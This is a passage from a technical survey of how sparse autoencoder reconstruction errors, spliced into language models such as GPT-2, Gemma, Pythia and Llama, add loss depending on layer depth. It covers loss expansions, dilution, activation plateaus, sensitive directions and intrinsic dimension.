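Dividing the joint loss by the number of spliced layers does not give the single-layer losses. At low *k*, the ordinary SAEs added far less loss when spliced in together than the sum of what they added individually. This is because a later splice replaces the whole stream, including the effects of earlier splices.

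One of the joint tests amounts to a single-layer test. In its "teacher-forced" version, each SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run of the model. If the splice covers every token, the reconstruction at layer 18 overwrites the effects of the three earlier splices, so only the splice at layer 18 affects the output. For the paper's own method at *k* = 320, the loss was 2.398 nats against a normal loss of 2.260, so the splice at layer 18 adds 0.138 nats.

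This figure is hard to compare with those for ordinary SAEs because Poduval and colleagues first predict each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer with a linear map, then train the SAE only on the part of the activation that the map doesn't predict. To rebuild layer 18, they start from the reconstruction at layer 0 and work upwards, adding each SAE's output. Up to 1,280 active latents can contribute to the result, four times the nominal *k*.

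The same applies to their results on Gemma 2 9B, where the last splice is always at layer 26. Under teacher forcing with *k* = 160, it added 0.026 to 0.058 nats, but each reconstruction drew on 640 to 1,120 latents. These values cannot fill the gap between layers 9 and 31 in the Gemma Scope measurements, because those used SAEs with just over 100 active latents.

### How much delta loss varies at one layer of Pythia-160M

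The Pythia SAEs that Yin and Yu tested come from SAEBench and sit at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, three quarters of the way through the model. They differ in design, width and L0, so they show how large the effects of those differences are at a fixed depth.

| Design | Width | L0 | Delta loss | Delta loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4,096 | 122 | 0.404 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | 155 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
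| TopK | 4,096 | 160 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| ReLU | 16,384 | 501 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| JumpReLU | 16,384 | 314 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| TopK | 4,096 | 640 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The highest delta loss in the table is 40 times the lowest, whereas the most and least harmful layers in Bloom's GPT-2 suite differ by a factor of about 13. Even among the three SAEs with 4,096 latents and an L0 between 122 and 160, the ReLU SAE adds more than three times as much loss as the others. Its lower L0 explains only a small part of the difference.

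The table also limits the use of the −0.6 rule for correcting differences in L0. Between the two TopK SAEs, which have the same width, the slope is

$$\frac{\ln(0.010/0.125)}{\ln(640/160)} \approx -1.8$$

This is three times as steep as the slope between *k* = 20 and *k* = 80. The residual stream of Pythia-160M has only 768 dimensions, so 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any vector in it exactly, and the error has to become very small as *k* approaches that number. The slope of −0.9 estimated for Gemma 2 2B covers L0 values up to 712, so it may be too steep for SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents for the same reason.

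ReLU SAEs do not show the same acceleration. At a width of 16,384, raising L0 from 164 to 501 reduced delta loss from 0.258 to 0.114, a log-log slope of −0.7. The L1 penalty shrinks the active latents however many there are, which probably limits the gain. Adjusting Bloom's ReLU profile with an exponent of −0.6 is therefore reasonable, at least judging by the Pythia data.

As a control, Yin and Yu repeated their fine-tuning on the first ReLU SAE in the table but froze its activation function. Extra training alone reduced delta loss from 0.404 to 0.358, while also training the activation function reduced it to 0.187, so about four fifths of the improvement came from the new activation function. Removing the faults of ReLU could therefore have produced most of the large improvements at layers 0 and 2 of GPT-2 small, which makes them weaker evidence that the SAEs at those layers were undertrained.

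### Depth profiles across models

According to He and colleagues, Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet cover only the middle layer and OpenAI's for GPT-4 cover only one late layer, so neither proprietary suite allows a comparison across depth. The evidence on delta loss below comes from the open models.

| Model and SAEs | Depths covered | L0 across layers | Delta loss with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
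| GPT-2 small, OpenAI | All 12 layers | Fixed at 32 | Rises at every layer |
| GPT-2 small, Bloom | Before each of 12 layers | Varies from 12 to 72 | Rises from 0.02 to 0.24, with a bump at layer 3 and a plateau from 5 to 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | All 26 layers | Several values per layer | Varies smoothly; 0.11 at the midpoint |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | All 42 layers; values for two | 105 and 118 at those two | Rises from 0.03 at layer 9 to 0.12 at layer 31 |
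| Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 | All layers | Shared targets | No trend stated |
| Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues | All 32 layers | About 50 | No trend stated; 0.162 at the midpoint |
| Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, Lawson and colleagues | All but the last layer | Fixed at 32 | No trend stated |
| Pythia-160M, Ghilardi and colleagues | All but the last layer | Can drift | Averages only |
| Pythia-160M, Yin and Yu | Layer 8 | Several values | One depth only |
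| Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues | Layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 | Same *k* at each layer | Joint splices only |

Delta loss also rises with depth in both GPT-2 suites and between the two measured depths of Gemma 2 9B. In the quoted figures, it falls only locally, in Bloom's suite, and fine-tuning or adjusting for L0 mostly removes those drops.

OpenAI's sweep is the only one of these with both a fixed L0 and a stated trend across a whole model. The two Gemma 2 9B SAEs have nearly equal L0 but cover only two depths. Llama Scope and the single-layer Pythia baselines of Lawson and colleagues also use a fixed L0, so they offer the best test of whether the rise in loss with depth extends beyond GPT-2 and Gemma. The Pythia baselines cover layers only up to the second-to-last.

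## How an error at one layer becomes loss at the output

In GPT-2 small, SAEs reconstruct the residual stream better at the last two layers than just before them, yet splicing in their reconstructions there increases the loss more. Reconstruction error depends only on how closely the spliced vector matches the original, but delta loss also depends on how the spliced vector affects the rest of the model. That effect varies with depth because the residual stream's norm grows and fewer layers remain to act on the error.

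### The loss to second order

Let *x* be the residual stream at the splice and *e* the error that the SAE adds to it. If the error is small, a Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top H e$$

Here *g* is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each entry of *x*, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. The splice replaces every token's vector, so *e* is all the tokens' errors joined into one long vector.

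The first term can have either sign. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the tokens so far, so its error can't depend on which token comes next. If the next token were drawn at random from the model's own predictions, *g·e* would average exactly zero. Real text isn't drawn that way, so a small nonzero average can remain. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and colleagues propose penalizing the size of this term during SAE training, along with a penalty that makes the latents' effects on the loss sparse. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, latents trained this way looked about as good as ordinary ones.

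For KL divergence the first term vanishes at every position. KL is zero when there is no error and can never be negative, so its slope at that point must be zero. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) derives the remaining quadratic term for the final projection, which turns the stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities. With *p* for the normal probabilities and δ for the errors in the logits, the result is

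$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\left(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions. In words, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit errors, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect on it. Logit errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a KL divergence of about 0.125 nats, roughly the increase in loss from a typical splice.

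For a splice at an earlier layer, δ is approximately *Je*, where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream at that layer. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) uses the same kind of quadratic form for changes to a network's hidden activations. The eigenvalues of the form's matrix determine how robust the output is to changes in each direction. In this approximation, depth affects the KL divergence through both *J* and the error *e*.

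### Relative error, norm and sensitivity

To separate the influences on delta loss, write the error as *e = r‖x‖u*, where *r* is the relative error and *u* is a vector of length 1 that gives the error's direction. Leaving out the first-order term,

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\; r^2 \;\|x\|^2\; (u^\top H u)$$

The last factor is how sensitive the loss is to an error of fixed length in direction *u*. Relative error measures only the first factor, and raw squared error measures only the product of the first two.

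The two Gemma 2 9B SAEs that Neuronpedia tested at layers 9 and 31 show how the factors can have opposing effects on the loss. Relative error, norm and KL divergence come from the measurements, and the sensitivity is calculated from them by solving the formula.

| Quantity in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 9 | Layer 31 | Layer 31 ÷ layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error, squared | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| Residual norm, squared | 15,400 | 197,000 | 12.8 |
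| Implied sensitivity | 0.000028 | 0.000012 | 0.4 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

An error of fixed length adds less than half as much loss at layer 31 as at layer 9. But the residual-stream vector is 3.6 times as long at layer 31, so an error of the same relative size is also 3.6 times as long and adds more loss overall. Because the published KL values are rounded, the ratio of the two layers' sensitivities could be between about 0.33 and 0.51. The decomposition is also rough because it uses averages over tokens and assumes that the errors are small enough for the expansion to hold.

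The end of GPT-2 small follows the same pattern. From layer 10 to layer 11 of Joseph Bloom's suite, the loss added per unit of FVU rises by about half, while the loss added per unit of raw squared error falls by about 27%. The choice of unit therefore determines whether layer 11 looks more or less sensitive than layer 10.

Sensitivity also varies between directions at a single layer. Delisle and Tan spliced SAEs into nine models, then repeated the test with SAEs that bypass the direction of greatest variance, which they restored exactly. This cut the added loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but by only 1% to 11% in the other eight models, which included GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 2 models. In those eight, the ordinary SAE may already reconstruct that direction well, or the later layers may be fairly insensitive to errors along it.

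### Dilution

The simplest account of the path from splice to output assumes that the later layers ignore the error. They add the same outputs as they would without the splice, and *e* stays in the running sum unchanged. Because the stream around it keeps growing, the error makes up a smaller and smaller share. If the norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer in a model with *N* layers, a relative error *r* at layer *l* becomes

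$$r_{\text{end}} = r\,\frac{\|x_l\|}{\|x_N\|} = \frac{r}{1.045^{\,N-l}}$$

In a 48-layer model such as GPT-2 XL, a relative error of 0.30 at layer 10 shrinks to about 0.06 by the end:

$$\frac{0.30}{1.045^{38}} \approx 0.06, \qquad \frac{0.30}{1.045^{8}} \approx 0.21$$

The same relative error at layer 40 shrinks only to about 0.21. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, dilution alone would make the later splice about 14 times as harmful. The example assumes one growth rate through the last layer, but the rate measured in GPT-2 XL holds only from layer 5 to layer 41.

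*SiameseNorm* (2026) uses the term dilution for the same effect on the outputs of the model's own layers.

Dilution correctly predicts that splicing at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B adds more loss than splicing at layer 9, but it overestimates the difference. If errors stayed in the stream unchanged, an error of a given length would reach the output the same from either layer, and the loss would be equally sensitive at both layers to errors in comparable directions. The splice at layer 31 would then add about nine times as much loss as the one at layer 9, but the measured ratio is about four. Early errors evidently do more harm than their diluted size implies, either because later layers amplify them or because they point in more damaging directions.

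### Later layers compute on the error

The trouble with the dilution account is that later layers do not ignore the error. Each sublayer normalizes the stream and computes its output from the result, error included. If Δ*a* and Δ*m* are the resulting changes in the outputs of attention and the MLP, the error at the end of the model is

$$e_N = e_l + \sum_{i=l+1}^{N}\left(\Delta a_i + \Delta m_i\right)$$

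These changes can add to the original error, cancel it or turn it into an error in another direction. John Hewitt makes this point in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Although the stream is a plain sum of sublayer outputs, a vector added at one layer changes every later output in a non-linear way, mostly because of the MLPs and the normalization. Attention also spreads the vector's effects between tokens. Hewitt accepts that added vectors often propagate in a well-behaved way in practice, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

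Joseph Miller tested how long an early vector remains important in GPT-2 XL by giving each sublayer only the outputs of the previous *k* layers instead of the whole stream. The smallest *k* that leaves the model's behaviour essentially intact is its effective layer horizon. The loss was nearly 9 nats for small *k* and fell smoothly towards the normal 3.14 as *k* grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output from 10 to 25 layers back has lost between a third and two thirds of its relative size, but removing it still raises the loss substantially.

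The experiment doesn't measure the range of influence cleanly. A larger *k* reaches further back, but it also restores a completely normal input to more of the early layers, and both lower the loss. Removing whole outputs is also a far larger change than adding an SAE error. GPT-2 small seemed too shallow to have a layer horizon, so an error at any of its layers probably stays relevant to the end.

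Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and found that the contributions of later layers changed substantially when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. They conclude that the first half integrates information and the second half mostly refines the output probabilities. An early SAE error can therefore change what many later layers compute, while a late one affects the predictions more directly.

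*Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small perturbations of a single token's vector from layer to layer. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Their size at a given layer was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This early growth could help explain why Gemma's early splice does more harm than dilution predicts. The late shrinkage would reduce errors that enter before the last few layers more than errors that enter within those layers.

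### Correction and activation plateaus

Several experiments suggest that later layers actively reduce some perturbations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the stream and compared the result with an unmodified run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1. Dilution alone would produce that result, but the difference between the streams also shrank exponentially along the direction of the injected vector. Dilution can't explain this, because an error that merely stayed in the stream would keep its full length in that direction. The later layers must have written something that partly cancelled the injected vector, though they may still have left errors in other directions.

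Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) describe a related effect in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token texts and rotated the last token's residual-stream vector near the start of the model towards random directions, without changing its length. The KL divergence at the output barely increased until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose immediately.

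A rotation of 40 degrees moves the vector by 68% of its own length, a larger relative error than most SAEs make. The layer 12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees, yet it adds 0.11 nats. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and layers differ and a splice disturbs every token instead of only the last. But the contrast suggests that SAE errors do not behave like random rotations.

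Plateaus depend on how many layers follow the perturbation. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and gradually moved that token's activation from its value in the first text to its value in the second. For some pairs, activations in later layers stayed close to those of the first text, then switched abruptly and stayed close to those of the second.

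Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Early layers had a stronger effect than late ones when the number of layers between the change and the measurement was held fixed. When Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLP outputs, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing attention made little difference. A version of the model without layer norm had nearly the same plateaus. These results tie the effect to the MLPs, which respond weakly to changes within a plateau and strongly near its boundary. These responses roughly multiply over many layers.

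Besides dilution, this is a second reason to expect SAE errors to do more harm late in the model. Many later MLPs can suppress an early error that stays within its plateau, whereas a late error has fewer MLPs after it, and they suppress it more weakly. But an error that crosses its plateau's boundary does more harm early in the model, because the later layers enlarge the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such regions after the first layer. Texts with different meanings tend to fall in different regions. Untrained models do not have these regions, and the boundaries between them sharpen with training and model size. A larger model may therefore tolerate a small early error better, but its output may also change more abruptly when the error is slightly too large.

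An SAE reconstruction may be less robust to small errors than a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents and found weaker plateaus around them than around real ones. A reconstruction is also a sum of latents, but the SAE fits that sum to a real activation, so the plateau around it could be intermediate in strength.

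### Natural regions and wrong answers

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for error correction in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They inserted several kinds of synthetic activation into the stream, including random draws with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The norms of natural activations usually grow moderately as they pass through further layers, but the norms of the synthetic ones shrank at many layers, which can happen only if sublayer outputs point against the stream. At the best layer of each model, norm growth alone was enough to distinguish a natural activation from one of the matched random draws more than 96% of the time.

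The difference faded with depth, and after enough layers the norms of synthetic activations grew at nearly the same rate as those of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the layers gradually move the synthetic activations into regions where natural activations lie. This correction seems to be spread over many layers, so an error introduced near the end would be only partly corrected.

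The later layers can return an activation to a natural region without returning it to the right activation. Finlayson and colleagues also examined the space between pairs of natural activations and found a zone that the later layers stretch, so that points on either side of it move apart. Pairs of synthetic activations usually had no such zone between them. If an SAE reconstruction landed on the wrong side of a stretched zone, the later layers would move it towards the activation of some other text. The model would then make fluent predictions that don't fit the context, and the loss would rise.

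### After the last layer

When the splice comes after the last layer, no later sublayer can correct or amplify the error. The only steps left are the final normalization and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the normalized stream into logits. Normalization removes the vector's length, so the predictions depend only on its direction. A reconstruction with the right direction but 90% of the right length gives the same predictions as the original, apart from a negligible effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero in the normalization.

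At an earlier layer, the same 10% shrinkage increases the loss because the next sublayer adds an output of normal size to the shrunken stream, so the result points in a different direction than it would have without the shrinkage.

Normalization removes errors in length, but this does not help an ordinary SAE much because nearly all of its error is in direction. An SAE after the last layer with the same average cosine and lengths as the Gemma 2 2B SAE at layer 12 would have a relative error of 0.39. Rescaling its reconstruction to the original activation's length would raise the relative error slightly, to 0.40.

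The predictions are also easier to analyse at the last layer because, as Hewitt notes, they are log-linear in it. Each logit is a fixed linear function of the normalized stream, so differences between log probabilities are linear in it too. For a small error, the logit errors are therefore the component of *e* perpendicular to *x*, divided by the length of *x* and multiplied by known weights. The variance formula then gives the KL divergence without a model of intermediate layers.

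Dilution and correction both weaken towards the last layer, which fits the results for GPT-2 small, where delta loss rises steadily with layer, including over the last two layers. No later layer can repair an error made at the last layer, but the error still does little harm if it lies in directions that barely change the logits of likely tokens. This weakening therefore doesn't determine how large the delta loss is at the last layer.

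### Random errors of the same size

Replacing the SAE's error with a random error of the same length tests whether a layer is sensitive to errors in general or the SAE's errors there are unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, ran this test with Bloom's SAEs at every layer of GPT-2 small, on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For each token, Gurnee spliced in either the reconstruction or a randomly chosen point at the same distance from the original activation.

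The SAE error did more harm than the random error at every layer. Its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and its delta loss was roughly 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution had shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few extreme tokens. The difference also remained when baselines corrected for the reduced length of the reconstructions. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, perhaps because splicing them in replaces much less of the stream.

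SAE errors at different tokens might also reinforce one another while random errors average out, so Gurnee repeated the test with a splice only at token 32 of each text. At every layer, the SAE error still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random error at that token. The same held for the following token, except at layer 11, where only one attention sublayer remains to carry the error to the next token.

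The harm varied widely between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random errors for each of several individual tokens at layer 6. Many SAE reconstructions were no worse than the typical random error, but many were far worse. A token's excess harm over random errors at one layer correlated most strongly with its excess at other layers, so some tokens are hard for SAEs at several layers. Rare tokens were not systematically worse than common ones.

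Commenters on the post questioned the baseline. A random direction in the 768-dimensional stream is spread evenly over all dimensions, many of which the later layers may barely use. An SAE error lies more in the directions along which real activations vary. In the expansion, the loss from random errors depends on the average sensitivity over all directions, while SAE errors may lie more in the sensitive ones. Suppose that a tenth of the directions have a sensitivity of 10 and the rest have a sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity for a random error is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. For an SAE error with half its squared length in the sensitive tenth, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, or 2.9 times as much. This ratio is within Gurnee's range and doesn't require anything pathological about the SAE.

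Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced Gurnee's result and added two more realistic kinds of random error, both scaled to the length of the SAE error. One pointed along the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts, and the other along the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both caused a larger KL divergence than evenly spread noise did, generally closer to that of the SAE. At layer 6 the KL divergence was nearly the same as the SAE's, for SAEs with a range of L0s, so most of the apparent pathology at that layer disappears when the random errors are realistic.

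### Sensitive directions

The realistic baselines came out of a dispute about whether models respond especially strongly to the directions of meaningful features. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that an activation left the plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that both movements also subtract part of the original activation, and that this subtraction itself has a large effect. Without it, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in the result.

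Jack Lindsey set single SAE latents to zero or doubled them in the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. This generally raised the loss more than other perturbations of the same length, as Anthropic reported in its 2024 updates. The results were preliminary and cover one depth, but they show why leaving out a latent can raise the loss more than its length suggests.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that cancels out differences in overall sensitivity. They rotated the residual stream towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer had changed by a set amount. If the two directions are equally sensitive and do not interact, a second-order expansion predicts that an equal mixture produces that change at the same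 angle as either direction alone. They describe the result with an exponent *p*, which is 2 in that case and higher if mixtures need a larger angle.

For perturbations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, the average *p* was 2.03 for random directions, 2.28 for the directions of frequently active SAE latents, and 2.42 for directions computed from pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. For that last type, *p* was also above 2 at layers 5, 10 and 20, and in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

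An error concentrated on a few feature directions therefore does more harm than the quadratic formula predicts, compared with an equally long error spread over many. The departure is small for two directions. In their model, an error shared equally among *n* directions can be longer by a factor of

$$n^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

before it has the same effect. With *p* = 2.28, that is 4% for two directions. If the formula also holds for larger mixtures, which the researchers did not test, it is 27% for fifty. Plateaus are a more serious problem for the expansion, since the response can stay nearly flat and then rise steeply. The quadratic formula is most useful for small errors and for comparing the factors at different layers, and least reliable for SAEs with very low L0.

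### Does the excess harm change with depth?

Gurnee's ratios allow an estimate of how much of GPT-2 small's depth profile comes from SAE errors being worse than random ones. Yin and Yu measured the delta loss of the same SAEs on the same kind of text. Dividing their values by 2 and by 4 gives a range for the loss that random errors of equal length would add, and the remainder is the extra loss from the SAE errors.

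| Layer of GPT-2 small | Delta loss with the SAE | Estimated delta loss with equal random error | Estimated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.005–0.011 | 0.011–0.016 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.017–0.033 | 0.033–0.050 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.031–0.062 | 0.062–0.093 |
| 6 | 0.142 | 0.036–0.071 | 0.071–0.107 |
| 9 | 0.162 | 0.041–0.081 | 0.081–0.122 |
| 11 | 0.243 | 0.061–0.122 | 0.122–0.182 |

In nats, the excess grows with depth and is at least seven times as large at layer 11 as at layer 0. But it is always about one to three times the harm from random error, so relative to that harm it varies by at most a factor of about three between layers. Delta loss is nearly 12 times as high at layer 11 as at layer 0, so the harm from random errors of matching length must also grow by a factor of at least five or six between those layers. Most of the rise in delta loss in this suite comes from longer errors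 and the model's response to errors in general, and much less comes from SAE errors becoming especially harmful with depth.

The comparison with realistic random errors is less settled. Lee and Heimersheim found "considerable variance depending on the layer" in how closely their baselines matched the SAE, and did not describe a steady trend from early to late layers. The forum version of their study lists three possible causes: the artificial activations may be a poor imitation at some layers, the SAEs may differ in quality, or some layers of GPT-2 small may be unusual. Bloom's suite has only one SAE per layer, and their L0s differ, so a test on that suite alone can't separate the effect of SAE quality from that of the layer itself.

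## Why activations at some depths are harder to reconstruct

SAEs of equal sparsity and width reconstruct activations at some layers of a model better than at others, but the depth of the hardest layer varies between models. Of three depths tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the middle one has the lowest error, while in Qwen3 8B the middle one has the highest. These differences could arise because activations hold different information at different depths, or because the training suits some layers better than others.

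### Error at three depths in five models

Delisle and Tan ran published SAEs on Wikipedia text in 128-token contexts. They report both the ordinary FVU and a content FVU, which excludes the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. The table gives the values for an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, in that order.

| Model | SAE width | Layers | L0 | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
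| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 6, 12, 22 | 76, 82, 72 | 0.19, 0.21, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.26, 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 9, 21, 35 | 114, 127, 122 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.28, 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 7, 13, 22 | 58, 61, 62 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 6, 16, 27 | 31, 32, 29 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65,536 | 7, 18, 30 | 50 (nominal) | 0.24, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.31 |

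The early layer is never the hardest of the three to reconstruct, as measured by content FVU. The late layer is hardest in Llama, and the middle layer is hardest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3. The middle and late layers are almost level in the other Gemma models. OpenAI covered all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, where the error rises with depth until the last two layers.

Ordinary FVU can reverse the order of difficulty. In Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 is the easiest of the three layers to reconstruct by ordinary FVU but the hardest by content FVU. The ratio between the two measures implies that one direction holds about 36% of the variance at layer 21, compared with 4% or 5% at the other two layers. The SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which lowers the ordinary FVU.

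A few extreme tokens distort the Qwen3 results even more. The Qwen3 row excludes the 0.8% of tokens whose norms are more than five times the median, because the SAEs' developers removed such tokens from training. With those tokens included, the ordinary FVU is 1.02 at layer 7, 0.23 at layer 18 and 0.07 at layer 30, so layer 7 appears to be the hardest to reconstruct instead of the easiest.

Three depths are too few to locate a peak. With only one SAE per layer, differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance. The Llama SAEs also activate only about 30 latents on this text instead of the 50 set in training, so their errors are probably higher here than on longer and more varied documents.

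### From token identity to context

At the start of the model, the residual stream holds little beyond the current token. An SAE with a latent for each common token could reconstruct it from very few active latents. Later layers add information about grammar, topic and what may come next. If more features are present at once, an SAE with a fixed L0 leaves more of them out, and the reconstruction error should rise with depth until the model starts to discard information.

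In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured how far into a model token identity continues to dominate. They took 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, recorded the final token's activation at every layer of Qwen3 8B, and looked at each activation's nearest neighbours. In the early and middle layers, almost all the neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun. By the final layers, that share had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the samples with the largest number of distinct nouns, which was still far above chance.

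Token identity therefore organizes the activations well past the first few layers. It can't be the only thing that determines how easy they are to reconstruct, because content FVU in Qwen3 8B is over a third higher at layer 18, in the middle of the model, than at layer 7. Context evidently makes the activations of a single noun vary more long before the clusters for different nouns begin to mix.

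Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE errors more directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They predicted the size of the error on each token in Gemma 2 9B, layer by layer. In the first few layers, token identity alone predicted the error better than a linear function of the whole activation did. In later layers, token identity was a much worse predictor. How hard a token is to reconstruct therefore depends mainly on the token itself in early layers and on its context in later ones, as the explanation predicts.

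This doesn't prove that later activations contain more features. L0 is higher at later layers in Bloom's GPT-2 suite and in the multi-layer Gemma Scope 2 models, which also suggests more features, but an SAE may use more latents because its directions fit the activations less well.

### Intrinsic dimension by layer

Nobody knows the true number of features in an activation, so researchers use estimates of dimension as a stand-in. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a point lies among its neighbours. If points fill *d* dimensions evenly, the number within a distance *r* of a given point grows as *r* to the power *d*. With $r_k$ for the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, this gives

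$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

In 20 dimensions, for example, the 32nd neighbour is only 3.5% farther away than the 16th.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer of five 32-layer models, using the last token of 20-token texts. In Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, the dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller except in OLMo. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of only 19 to 22 in six smaller models, or 1% to 3% of the dimensions in the residual stream.

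Intrinsic dimension only partly predicts which layers are hardest to reconstruct. It is highest in the first half of most models, which roughly matches the middle-layer error peaks in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In GPT-2 small, however, the error keeps rising into the last quarter of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 is easier to reconstruct than layers 6 and 27, although it lies within the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

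Part of the mismatch arises because intrinsic dimension is not a measure of how many features there are. Suppose each activation points along one of 10,000 directions and varies only in length. Its neighbours lie on the same line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but an SAE needs 10,000 latents, with one active on each token. A curved 20-dimensional surface can also need many more than 20 straight directions. In GPT-2 small, the intrinsic dimension peaks at about 22, but OpenAI's layer 8 SAE, with 32 active latents per token, still left 18% of the variance unexplained in Delisle and Tan's test.

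Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the sample. Osman and colleagues found that nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when both samples had the same number of distinct words and the same number of examples per word. When all the neighbours used in the calculation belong to one noun, the estimate measures how that noun's activation varies with context. With more neighbours, or fewer examples per noun, it measures variation between nouns. In samples near the switch between the two, the estimate started low in the early layers and rose with depth until it reached the estimates for more varied samples. A depth profile of intrinsic dimension can therefore mix variation within words with variation between them.

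The effect of shuffling a text's words on intrinsic dimension depends on which tokens' activations are compared. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts and found that shuffling kept the dimension low at all layers. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, compared the tokens within a single prompt and found that shuffling raised the dimension. An SAE has to reconstruct the activations of all tokens in all texts, so neither estimate exactly describes its data.

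### Effective rank and one dominant direction

Effective rank measures how evenly activations spread over straight directions. With σ for the singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions, it is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective dimensionality of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B after leaving out activations with extreme norms. It was 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23, out of 4,096 dimensions. A difference of about 1% can't explain much of the variation in reconstruction error between those layers.

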